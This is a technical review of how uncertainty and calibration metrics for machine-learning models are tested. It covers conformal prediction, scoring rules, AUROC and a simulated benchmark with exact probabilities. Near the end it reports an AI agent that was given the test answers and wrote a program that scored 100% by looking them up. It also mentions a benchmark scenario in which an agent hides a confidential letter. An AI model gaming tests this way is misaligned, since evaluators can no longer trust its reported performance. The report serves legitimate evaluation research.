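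In Pernot's simulations, each with 5,000 cases, a correct test should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated models. When the uncertainties were very heavy-tailed, the variance comparison rejected more than 20%, while the z-score test stayed at about 5%. When the errors were heavy-tailed even after division by the stated uncertainty, both tests rejected more than 30%. Sorting cases into bins by stated uncertainty removes the problem caused by heavy-tailed uncertainties but not the one caused by heavy-tailed scaled errors, so ENCE can fail in the same way.

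Pernot prefers the z-score test for average calibration, and suggests intervals or full distributions where tails are heavy. Interval coverage is more stable because a huge miss counts the same as a small one. That is also a weakness in safety-critical use, since a braking system that misjudges a distance by 50 metres is more dangerous than one that misjudges it by 50 centimetres. The tester should therefore report the size of the misses as well.

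### Statistics with no fixed target

A perfectly calibrated model has an average squared z-score of 1, but its expected ENCE, like its expected ECE, is above zero. With 100 cases in each bin and normal errors, its ENCE is about 0.06. The correlation between error size and stated uncertainty has no fixed target either. It should be positive but can't reach 1, because even a very uncertain prediction is sometimes nearly right by luck.

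One solution is to simulate the value that a calibrated model would get. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a shape for the errors, such as a normal distribution.
2. For each real case, draw an artificial error of that shape with the model's stated standard deviation.
3. Calculate the statistic on these artificial errors.
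4. Repeat about 10,000 times and take the average as the reference value.
5. Check whether the reference lies inside a bootstrap interval around the statistic's actual value.

The result depends on the shape chosen in the first step, which the tester usually doesn't know. With a common heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with six degrees of freedom), the ENCE of a calibrated model with 100 cases per bin rises from about 0.06 to roughly 0.08. A measured value of 0.07 would then be worse or better than expected depending on the assumed shape. The errors were clearly not normal in at least seven of the nine chemistry datasets, and for one dataset the choice of shape decided whether the model passed.

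Pernot recommends trying at least two shapes, and not validating a model with the statistic if the reference values differ by more than their sampling error. ENCE and the correlation both failed this test. They can still help compare models on the same data with the same bins, but a published ENCE of 0.05 on its own doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

### How often the metrics conflict

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They trained an ensemble of five networks on each dataset, then ranked the datasets by the ensemble's score on each metric. If the metrics measured the same thing, the rankings would be similar.

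Instead, most of the metrics fell into two groups. One contained the proper scoring rules and measures of accuracy, and the other contained metrics that use bins or several confidence levels, including ENCE and a score based on the percentile check described above. On the real data, some rankings from one group partly reversed those from the other. For a dataset on forest fires, the model ranked among the most reliable under the scoring rules and as the least reliable under the other group.

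Some of this is expected, because scoring rules also reward accuracy, and a model can make small errors but estimate their size badly. The next result is more worrying because it comes from comparing each model only with itself. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the models for the real datasets and counted any change of more than 3% in a metric. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved and at least one got worse. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

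To find out which metrics were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated predictions with normal errors and then damaged them in four ways, such as reducing every stated standard deviation by 10%. ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which combines interval width with a penalty for low coverage, detected the damage most reliably. They recommend ENCE in particular, with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases.

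This recommendation warrants caution for two reasons. First, the 3% threshold favours metrics that are close to zero for a calibrated model. Reducing the standard deviations by 10% gives an ENCE of about 0.11, several times its starting value on a large test set. The same change worsens a proper scoring rule such as log loss by only about 0.01, which is often less than 3% of the total. Second, the simulated errors were normal, and Pernot found that ENCE is unreliable when errors have heavy tails. ENCE is a reasonable choice only if a tester has checked the errors for heavy tails.

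CWC has a different weakness, a sudden jump when coverage falls below its target. With the usual settings, it equals the average width of the intervals, relative to the range of the data, as long as coverage reaches the target. Just below the target, it is twice that width. For a 90% target, it is 2.6 times the width at 89% coverage and 13 times at 85%. With 500 test cases, chance alone typically moves measured coverage by more than a percentage point, so two equally good models can get very different scores.

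### Split conformal prediction

The methods so far check intervals that a model has already produced, whereas conformal prediction builds intervals with a guaranteed coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and train the model on the first.
2. Run the model on the n cases in the second part and record the size of each error.
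3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the allowed miss rate. For 90% intervals and 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest error.
4. Give every new case an interval that extends by this amount on either side of the prediction.

If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 held-out cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true value is inside the interval. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed, though a poor model will have wide intervals.

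When the model chooses among several answers, the method produces a prediction set. The developer scores how badly each answer fits the model's probabilities, finds the threshold in the same way, and includes every answer that scores below it.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. This is true if they are all independent draws from one population. It can fail if the new case comes from another hospital or a later year. Some conformal methods try to correct for such changes.

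The 90% is also an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. A particular sample gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low, and that threshold applies to every later patient. The long-run coverage of the resulting intervals typically differs from 90% by about 3 points with 99 held-out cases and by about 1 point with 1,000. A hospital that needs at least 90% coverage from its own installation should therefore aim for more than 90%.

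The guarantee also doesn't solve the problem in the blood pressure example. If the developer applied these steps to the same mix of patients, everyone would get an interval of about ±12, which would cover 90% of all patients but only 58% of those with kidney disease. The developer can instead divide each error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be for similar patients, which makes the intervals wider for harder cases. The overall guarantee still holds, but coverage among the harder cases depends on how good that estimate is.

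### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every individual

A patient would like the interval to have a 90% chance of being right for someone with exactly their characteristics. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) call this conditional coverage and contrast it with the average guarantee, under which a doctor's statements could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25.

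Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. For continuous inputs, such as exact age or weight, a method that guarantees a given level of coverage at almost every input, whatever the population, must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

The reason is that no two patients are exactly alike. Suppose a new patient is 52.318 years old and weighs 71.46 kg. No earlier patient had exactly these values, so the data can't rule out that outcomes for such a patient are completely different from those of similar patients. A method that makes no assumptions therefore can't exclude any outcome. Developers usually assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. With enough data, this assumption allows coverage close to the target for each patient, but the guarantee depends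 on how well the assumption holds.

A weaker aim is to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to do this is to use 99.5% intervals, which miss only 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better. If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and covering smaller groups requires even wider ones.

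The problem is manageable if the tester names the groups in advance. The developer can then run the last steps of the conformal method separately in each group, and the counting argument applies within each one. If a patient belongs to several overlapping groups, the developer can use the widest of the intervals, with a small correction. Multicalibration is a similar requirement for probabilities. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* is one of several more recent works on guarantees that are weaker than one for each individual but stronger than one that holds only on average. Some of these works add assumptions about the data.

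### A shortfall in survey data

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested conformal prediction on a Pew Research Center survey of American adults. The models predicted how positive or negative each of 4,591 people expected AI's impact to be, on a five-point scale. Rafe and Das aimed for 90% coverage, repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the data, and compared 12 groups defined by race and education.

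With the best model, the prediction sets contained the true answer 90.5% of the time overall. But coverage was 88.7% for Hispanic college graduates and 86.7% for Black college graduates, compared with 92.3% for the best-covered group. The sets were also not very informative, since they included an average of 3.2 of the five possible answers.

The survey included only 209 Hispanic college graduates, and chance can easily move coverage by 2 points in a group that small, so a shortfall of 1.3 points is weak evidence on its own. But the model's overconfidence for this group also suggests that the shortfall is real. Its average confidence was 56% and its accuracy 44%, the largest gap of any group.

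Rafe and Das then gave each group its own threshold, and concluded that this made matters worse. Their main measure, the difference in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups in each split, rose on average from 13.5 to 14.7 points. However, some groups had only about 30 to 50 people in each test set, so chance alone would produce a difference of around 10 points. When each group's coverage is averaged over all 100 splits, the separate thresholds narrowed the range between groups. The lowest figure rose from 86.7% to 89.7%, and Hispanic college graduates reached 91.7%.

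These results are compatible because separate thresholds removed most of the persistent shortfall, but each threshold came from as few as 32 people and so varied a lot between splits. A developer has only one split and could be unlucky. Rafe and Das also tried moving the thresholds of small groups towards the overall one. This raised the lowest average coverage to 89.5% with less variation, but it has no formal guarantee. Collecting more labelled cases from the small groups is more reliable.

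### Putting an error bar on a probability

Conformal methods can also bound the calibration error of a probability. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) does this for robots steered by neural networks that take only camera images as input. A second model uses recent images to predict the probability that the robot will be safe a set number of steps later, for instance that a racing car will still be on the track.

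After recalibrating these probabilities, they sorted held-out cases into bins of equal size by predicted probability. They drew many random samples from each bin, allowing repeats, and measured the gap in each sample between the average prediction and the share of cases that turned out safe. They used the 95th percentile of these gaps as the bound for that bin, as in split conformal prediction.

On test data, the bounds held for 96.2% of samples for a simulated racing car, 96.1% for a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and 98.5% for a small physical car. The bounds averaged 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points, respectively. For the racing car, a predicted 90% chance of safety would become a range of roughly 81% to 99%. The chance of leaving the track could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, which may be too wide a range to decide whether the car should slow down.

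The bound applies to the average of many predictions in a bin, not to a single moment on the track, so errors on straight stretches and on bends can still cancel out. The guarantee also assumes that each case comes from an independent run. Mao and colleagues therefore could not apply it directly to successive moments of one drive, because an error at the start of a bend is likely to continue through the bend.

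## Testing whether uncertainty finds errors and improves decisions

In the invented calibration table above, the model classified 816 of 1,000 scans correctly. If it had reported its overall accuracy of 81.6% as its confidence on every scan, its ECE would have been zero, but a hospital able to review half of the scans would have had to pick them at random. The actual model had an ECE of 5.8 points but was far more useful for choosing which scans to review, because the 500 scans with confidence above 90% contained 45 errors and the other 500 contained 139.

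### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score contains separate terms for calibration and for the ability to tell cases apart. The tester groups cases that have the same stated probability. With N cases in total, nₖ cases in group k, a stated probability fₖ, an observed frequency oₖ and an overall frequency ō,

Brier score = Σ (nₖ / N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

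The first term, reliability, is the squared calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency. It has a minus sign because larger differences improve the score. The last term depends only on the base rate, here the share of correct answers.

The Brier skill score compares a model with the constant predictor. It is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by ō(1 − ō), so the constant predictor gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. For the 1,000 scans, treating every scan in a bin as having the bin's average confidence, the results are:

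| Confidence reported | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the calibration table | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.07 |
| The same, after perfect recalibration | 0 | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.137 | 0.09 |
| Always 81.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Always 97% | 0.024 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.174 | −0.16 |

Recalibration can reduce the first term to zero, but it can't increase resolution, because it gives the same new value to every scan in a group. The table also shows that an estimate can be useful even when its skill score is low. The skill is only 0.07, but reviewing the less confident half of the scans would leave an error rate of 9% in the unreviewed half, compared with 18.4% overall.

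### Ranking errors and accepting answers

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every wrong answer has higher uncertainty than every correct one, and 0.5 if all answers have the same uncertainty. It is 0.69 for the model in the calibration table. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change it.

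In selective prediction, a risk curve shows what this ranking achieves. The tester accepts the most confident answers first and plots the error rate among accepted answers against the acceptance rate:

| Answers accepted | Acceptance rate | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Accepted errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 90% | 50% | 45 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
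| Above 80% | 70% | 85 | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Above 70% | 85% | 127 | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Above 60% | 95% | 157 | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| All | 100% | 184 | 18.4% | 18.4% |

For the constant predictor, the curve would be flat at 18.4%. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of 10% could let this model decide half of the cases, but not 70%.

A tester should also compare any specialised estimator with the model's ordinary confidence, which the model already produces. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison on seven datasets of tabular records. For an ensemble of ten networks, total uncertainty and the ensemble's plain confidence both had an AUROC of 0.798 for detecting errors, while the epistemic part alone scored 0.748. Scores derived from conformal prediction were worse than plain confidence for every model they tested.

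### Flaws in common summaries of the risk curve

Researchers who develop new estimators often want to summarize the risk curve in one number, most commonly the area under it, which averages the error rate among accepted answers over all acceptance rates. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average depends too heavily on a few very confident errors.

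The most confident answers count at every acceptance rate, including tiny ones. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, the curve of error rate against acceptance rate starts at 100% and falls only gradually as the tester accepts more answers. With 1,000 cases, an error on that answer adds about 11 times as much to the area under the curve as an error on the 500th most confident one.

A hospital that accepts the most confident half of a model's answers is equally exposed to every error among them, whether it was the most confident answer or the 400th. Extra weight on confident errors therefore doesn't reflect the hospital's risk, though it may sound right for safety-critical use. The extra weight comes mostly from acceptance rates too low for anyone to use.

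Traub and colleagues found a case in which a few confident errors reversed a comparison between two methods. On a standard set of small photos, one method had higher accuracy and better discrimination than the other, but its area under the risk curve was worse. The four most confident of its 446 errors caused large peaks at the start of the curve. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so these may not have been real mistakes.

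Other common measures have different problems:

- **AUROC ignores accuracy.** Suppose a change to the scan model makes it misclassify 100 scans that it used to get right with high confidence, but it now gives those scans the lowest confidence of all. Its AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.79 because the new errors are easy to detect, while its accuracy falls from 81.6% to 71.6%.
- **Subtracting the best possible area doesn't isolate discrimination.** Some researchers subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give, hoping to remove the effect of accuracy, but the result still depends on accuracy.
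- **The Brier score and log loss mix ranking with calibration.** They also don't work for bare scores.

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the last column of the table above instead, which counts accepted errors as a share of all cases. With accuracy a, the resulting area is

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The area falls whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. It is 0.063 for the scan model, compared with 0.092 for the constant predictor and 0.017 for a perfect ranking. The change that raised AUROC to 0.79 would worsen the area to 0.084. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this area changed which three scores were best on five of the datasets.

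The new area still averages over acceptance rates that a hospital may never use. Traub and colleagues consider the ordinary error rate among accepted answers appropriate once the hospital has chosen a threshold, because it measures the risk to a patient whose result the system has accepted.

### Confident mistakes in generated code

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give a clear example of recalibration without discrimination. They gave programming tasks to four open language models and ran each program against a set of tests. One measure of confidence was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) as it wrote the program.

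On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, CodeLlama passed 46.0%. Its average confidence was 92.5% on programs that passed and 91.9% on programs that failed. Recalibration on separate tasks cut its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but a constant prediction of 46% would also score 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54). Its skill score therefore rose from −0.849 to only 0.001. In Murphy's terms, recalibration removed a large reliability error and showed that the model's confidence had almost no resolution.

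The effect was even more misleading on BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, of which CodeLlama passed 6.5%. Recalibration reduced the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but skill was again about 0.001. The 0.061 looks excellent without the base rate because, when nearly every program fails, a model can get a low score by predicting failure every time.

On two of the benchmarks, Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested 17 uncertainty scores computed during or after generation. The best score differed across pairings of model and benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. Six scores computed before the model wrote any code had AUROCs no higher than 0.70.

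Selective prediction gave mixed results. Accepting only the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs raised the pass rate from 46% to 66%, so confidence held some information at the top of the ranking, even though skill over all the tasks was almost zero. But that tenth was only 38 programs, and chance typically moves the pass rate of a group that small by 8 points. On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident quarter of CodeLlama's programs passed, while a random quarter would have contained about 19 that did.

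Further training can also change how well a model's confidence ranks passing programs above failing ones. Before DeepSeek-Coder's developers trained it to follow instructions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.44 on MBPP+, which means its failing programs tended to have higher confidence than its passing ones. Afterwards the AUROC was 0.57. The same kind of training raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs from 87% to 92%, with no clear change in discrimination. A threshold tested on one version of a model may therefore not work on the next. All four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether larger commercial models behave the same way.

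### Hallucination, answer length and the choice of judge

A language model hallucinates when it makes a statement that the relevant evidence doesn't support. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators on three small open models and four tasks. The tasks were staying faithful to a supplied text, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to answer questions about things that don't exist.

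No estimator worked reliably everywhere. Most did moderately well or better on short factual questions, but many were close to chance at detecting unfaithfulness to a supplied text. The authors used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely rankings of the estimators agreed. Average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 between different tasks on the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71, depending on the task, between different models on the same task. An estimator that detected wrong short answers well was therefore only slightly more likely than others to detect unfaithful summaries well.

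Answer length explains some of the estimators' apparent success. On the faithfulness task with Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Counting tokens detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 estimators on that model and task. Human annotators marked an answer as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support, and a longer answer has more parts that might lack it. Length was therefore a real warning sign, but users can measure it without an uncertainty estimator.

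Agnimo and colleagues compared answers of similar length to find out what the estimators added beyond length. The probability of the whole answer was still informative for Mistral-7B in all five length groups, but it fell to chance level or below for both Llama models. Length therefore explained much of the result in some cases and little in others. Testers can check this by reporting AUROC within groups of similar length, alongside the AUROC of length alone.

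Length causes a more serious problem if it also affects how the tester judges correctness. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by an estimator and the measure of correctness systematically distorts AUROC, and can favour some estimators over others. Suppose long and short answers are equally common and equally accurate, but an automatic judge marks 40% of long answers wrong and only 20% of short ones. An estimator that gives long answers higher uncertainty, and uses no other information, would have an AUROC of 0.62 when the correct value is 0.5. That is within the range of the best scores in the code study. Testing more answers would make the 0.62 more precise but would not remove the bias.

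For three of the four tasks, Agnimo and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so they repeated the evaluation with a different one. The two judges largely agreed on the short answers and on the questions about nonexistent things. On long answers, the second judge found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers similarly by quality, and the comparison of estimators stayed stable. This suggests that the choice between these two judges matters little. However, both could share a bias, such as a preference for a certain length or style, which only a check against careful human labels could reveal.

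### What a metric assumes about the cost of errors

Even with correct labels, the best estimator depends on what the user will do with it. Suppose missing a disease does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a patient's probability of disease is p, the expected harm is 19p without treatment and 1 − p with it. These are equal at p = 0.05, so a doctor should treat every patient whose probability is higher.

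In an invented example, 1,000 patients fall into three groups. Eight of the 800 low-risk patients are ill, as are 12 of the 150 medium-risk patients and 30 of the 50 high-risk patients. Model A can't distinguish the low-risk group from the medium-risk group and gives both a 2.1% probability of illness, but it correctly gives the high-risk group 60%. Model B correctly gives the low-risk group 1%, but it can't distinguish the other two groups and gives both 21%. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

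| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Brier score | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Log loss | 0.131 | 0.148 |
| Ill patients missed with a threshold of 0.05 | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms with a threshold of 0.05 | 20 | 158 |
| Total cost, at 19 per miss and 1 per false alarm | 400 | 310 |

The doctor should use model B, even though model A has better accuracy, Brier score and log loss, and ECE doesn't distinguish the two. Model A would be the better choice if a miss were less than 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

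Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* by working out the losses implicit in each metric. They scale the losses so that a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c, which makes c the treatment threshold as well. A metric is decision-aligned if it always ranks models by their average loss over some distribution of c.

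The Brier score is such an average, with equal weight on every c. Take an ill patient to whom the model gives probability f. Every doctor whose threshold c is above f leaves the patient untreated, for a loss of 1 − c. Integrating 2(1 − c) from f to 1 gives (1 − f)², which is the patient's Brier penalty. Because the weights are equal, half of the total weight falls on decisions in which a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 5% on decisions in which a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

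Log loss has weights of 1 / (c(1 − c)), which grow without limit as c approaches 0 or 1 and one kind of error stops mattering. Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5, where both errors are equally bad. These links between scoring rules and how bad each error is were already known. Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights pathological, which seems too strong for the Brier score. Its equal weights are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the decision, though a hospital usually knows that a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall.

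ECE doesn't correspond to any set of weights for these decisions. Suppose the model lowers a healthy patient's probability from 4% to 3%. Whatever the doctor's threshold, this either helps or makes no difference. But ECE improves if the average confidence in that patient's bin was too high and worsens if it was too low. The change in ECE therefore depends on the other patients in the bin, even though the consequences of treating one patient in this setting don't. AUROC for error detection and the area under the risk curve also don't correspond to any such weights, because both depend on how each case ranks among the rest.

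A metric that isn't decision-aligned can still be useful. Gopalan and Hu proved that a low ECE limits how much a user can lose by taking a model's probabilities at face value, compared with making the best use of those same probabilities. Because the comparison is within one model, it doesn't help the user choose between two. Models A and B, for example, both have an ECE of zero, but their costs differ by 90.

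### Testing metrics with weights chosen in advance

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing plausible weights and then using the resulting average loss as the metric. For yes-or-no decisions, their weights peak at c = 0.1, where a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm. About 90% of the weight lies between ratios of 1.7 to 1 and 29 to 1.

They tested these metrics on ten classification models and ten models that predict numbers, with five datasets for each kind. They ranked the models by each metric and by the results of several kinds of decision, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Their own metrics agreed best with the results of the decisions those metrics were built for, partly because they drew the costs in the main experiments from the same weights that define the metrics. When they drew costs from quite different distributions, agreement fell somewhat, but their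 metrics remained among the best.

The case studies are a harder test because the payoffs come from real markets. For credit approval, the new metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the lender's returns. For choosing loans under a fixed budget, the new metric for selecting a few cases from a large pool came second. The third case was a wind farm that must decide a day ahead how much electricity to offer, and loses money if its forecast is wrong. Median agreement with profit was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for two of the new metrics. But across resampled sets of days, the middle 90% of results ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. Because both ranges include zero, the wind farm is better evidence that the usual metrics can mislead than that the new ones work.

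Chosen weights can also be wrong for a particular hospital. With the weights that peak at a ratio of nine to one, model A would still beat model B, because most of the weight lies at ratios below 11.5. Schneider and colleagues intend their metrics for general benchmarks, where nobody has fixed the decision yet. A hospital that knows its costs can calculate the total cost at its own threshold, as in the table, and do the same for nearby cost ratios if it is unsure of the exact one.

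### What ordinary test labels can establish

Some critics object more broadly that the standard metrics have no clear connection to true uncertainty. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2024) answers this objection for AUROC. It proves that, for a fixed model with two possible answers, a score reaches the highest possible AUROC for error detection exactly when it ranks inputs by their true probability of error. The tester needs only one ordinary label per case and doesn't have to know those probabilities.

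Comparing two inputs shows why. Suppose the model is wrong on one input with probability a and on the other with a smaller probability b. The pair affects AUROC only if the model gets exactly one of them wrong. It gets only the riskier input wrong with probability a(1 − b), and only the safer one wrong with probability b(1 − a). The difference is a − b, which is positive, so ranking the riskier input higher gives a better AUROC on average. The noise in individual labels averages out over many pairs.

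Pignet and colleagues also tested how well AUROC tracks the quality of imperfect scores. On simulated data with known error probabilities, they measured how closely each score's ranking matched the ranking by true error probability. The correlation between this match and AUROC was 0.95. On three real datasets, they used the spread of several people's labels as the reference, and the correlation ranged from 0.65 to nearly 1.

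They add that the area under the risk curve contains the same information as AUROC for a fixed model. But their formula is exactly twice the area Traub and colleagues proposed, not the older area under the error rate among accepted answers. Traub and colleagues give an example in which the older area changes while accuracy and AUROC stay the same.

The theorem shows that AUROC has a meaningful target, but it doesn't answer most of the criticism by Schneider and colleagues. It identifies the best possible score, but doesn't guarantee that the imperfect score with the higher AUROC is better at the threshold a hospital uses. It also assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases in use and that their labels are right. Labels from a biased judge would change which score has the highest possible AUROC.

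The target also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose a model clears one woman with a 10% chance that she has cancer, and recalls another with a 20% chance that she is healthy. Ranking by probability of error would send the recalled woman to a radiologist first. But if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19, the expected harm of leaving the model's decision unchecked is 1.9 units for the cleared woman and 0.2 for the recalled one.

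## Simulated data where the true uncertainty is known

A tester who writes the rules that generate each simulated case and its outcome can calculate the outcome's true probability, which can't be read from ordinary labels.

### Calculating the true probability

Suppose the tester invents a world of companies in which certain factors, such as the cash a company holds, fully determine whether it will default on its debts. The model reads a memo that mentions only some of these factors, so several different states of the company can lie behind the same memo. The true probability of default is then a ratio of two sums:

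P(default | memo) = Σ P(states that fit the memo and lead to default) / Σ P(all states that fit the memo).

For example, suppose exactly four states fit a memo, with probabilities 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and only the second and fourth lead to default. The true probability of default given the memo is (0.03 + 0.01) / 0.10 = 0.4.

A tester can compare this with the model's answer using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true probability is p and the model reports q,

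KL = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

The divergence is zero only if q equals p, and it is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A model that reports a probability of 0.2 when the true probability is 0.4 has a divergence of 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75, or about 0.105 nats.

This is also the model's regret under log loss, meaning its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor on the same input. Reporting 0.2 gives an expected log loss of 0.778, of which 0.673 is unavoidable because reporting the true probability, 0.4, would still give an expected loss of 0.673.

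KL divergence is especially sensitive to false certainty. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 10% gives a divergence of 0.144 nats, which is larger than for the 20-point error above. Reporting 0% for an event that can happen makes the divergence infinite.

### A benchmark with exact probabilities

ProbabilityBench, which Dai and colleagues released in October 2026, contains three simulated worlds. Models predict whether a paper will pass peer review, whether a company will default within a year, or whether an AI agent has hidden a confidential letter in a file name.

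In the credit world, a company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer and access to refinancing add up to less than its debt payments. The total also includes a random adjustment that no memo mentions, which is 0 in 76% of cases and otherwise 1 or 3 units up or down. Consider a company in a steady economy that owes 8 units and has 5 before counting its cash buffer. The benchmark's rules imply these probabilities:

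| Cash buffer | Share of such companies | True probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Limited (1 unit) | 48% | 97% |
| Moderate (3 units) | 27% | 12% |
| Substantial (5 units) | 25% | 3% |
| Not mentioned in the memo | | 51% |

The last figure is the average of the other three, weighted by their shares, so the true probability depends on what the memo reveals.

Each world has three settings that leave out progressively more information. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any predictor could reach with the information given. In the credit world, it is 2.6% when the memo includes all eight factors, 10.8% when the memo omits the cash buffer, and 16.7% when it also omits how soon the company must repay its loans. Without the random adjustment, the 10.8% would still be 9.9%, so nearly all of it comes from the missing buffer. This uncertainty is aleatoric for a reader of the memo, because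 reading more memos about other companies would not reveal this company's buffer.

Similarly, in the peer-review world, a paper is accepted if it has no serious flaw and its weighted score for qualities such as novelty, evidence and clarity, plus a random adjustment, is at least 11.5. The Bayes error rises from 3.4% to 9.1% when the memo omits novelty, and to 10.9% when it also omits technical validity.

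Turning the factors into text could change the true probability. For instance, if the memos of failing companies had a gloomier tone, a model could learn more from the text than the calculation assumes. Dai and colleagues therefore give each visible fact its own phrase, which depends only on that fact, and check that a program can recover every visible fact from the memo. The memos also contain irrelevant details, such as the number of pages, which the models must learn to ignore.

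### What the models got right

The models are not given the rules or the true probabilities, so they have to infer the pattern from example memos with known outcomes. In the main comparison, Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 examples each and tested them on 900 cases per world, using the middle setting. Eight of the models were general language models, and the other eight were decision models, which are built to return a probability for a question with fixed answers.

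OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models did well for their price, accounting for ten of the 14 cases across the three worlds in which no other model was both cheaper and closer to the truth. These rankings compare averages, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

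A second experiment varied the number of examples in the prompt from 0 to 50 for two models. In peer review, the decision model Jev improved from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, while the language model GPT-5.6 Luna got worse, from 0.199 to 0.411. Always reporting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would give an average of about 0.36 nats (calculated from the benchmark's published entropies), so with 50 examples Luna's probabilities were worse on average than a forecast that ignored the paper. In the credit world, more examples helped both models. A developer who adds examples to a prompt therefore needs to test the probabilities again, even if the examples are accurate and relevant.

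Knowing the Bayes error also lets evaluators spot scores that are too good. Dai and colleagues asked an AI agent to write a prediction program and, in one version of the task, let it read the test answers. In the credit world with all factors visible, one resulting program got 100% of the test cases right by looking up each memo's answer. The best possible predictor had an expected accuracy of only 97.5%, a limit nobody would know on real data. The program's choices had an expected accuracy of 96.1% under the true probabilities, and its accuracy on the test cases fell to 83.8% without the answer file.

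### Testing the tests

The same worlds can show whether common evaluation methods give the right answer. Dai and colleagues first tried two standard ways to estimate the Bayes error from labelled data. The simpler one predicts each case's outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar case in another part of the sample. If both cases have the same true probability p, their outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is between one and two times the best predictor's error rate, so the Bayes error lies between half the error rate from copying and the full rate.

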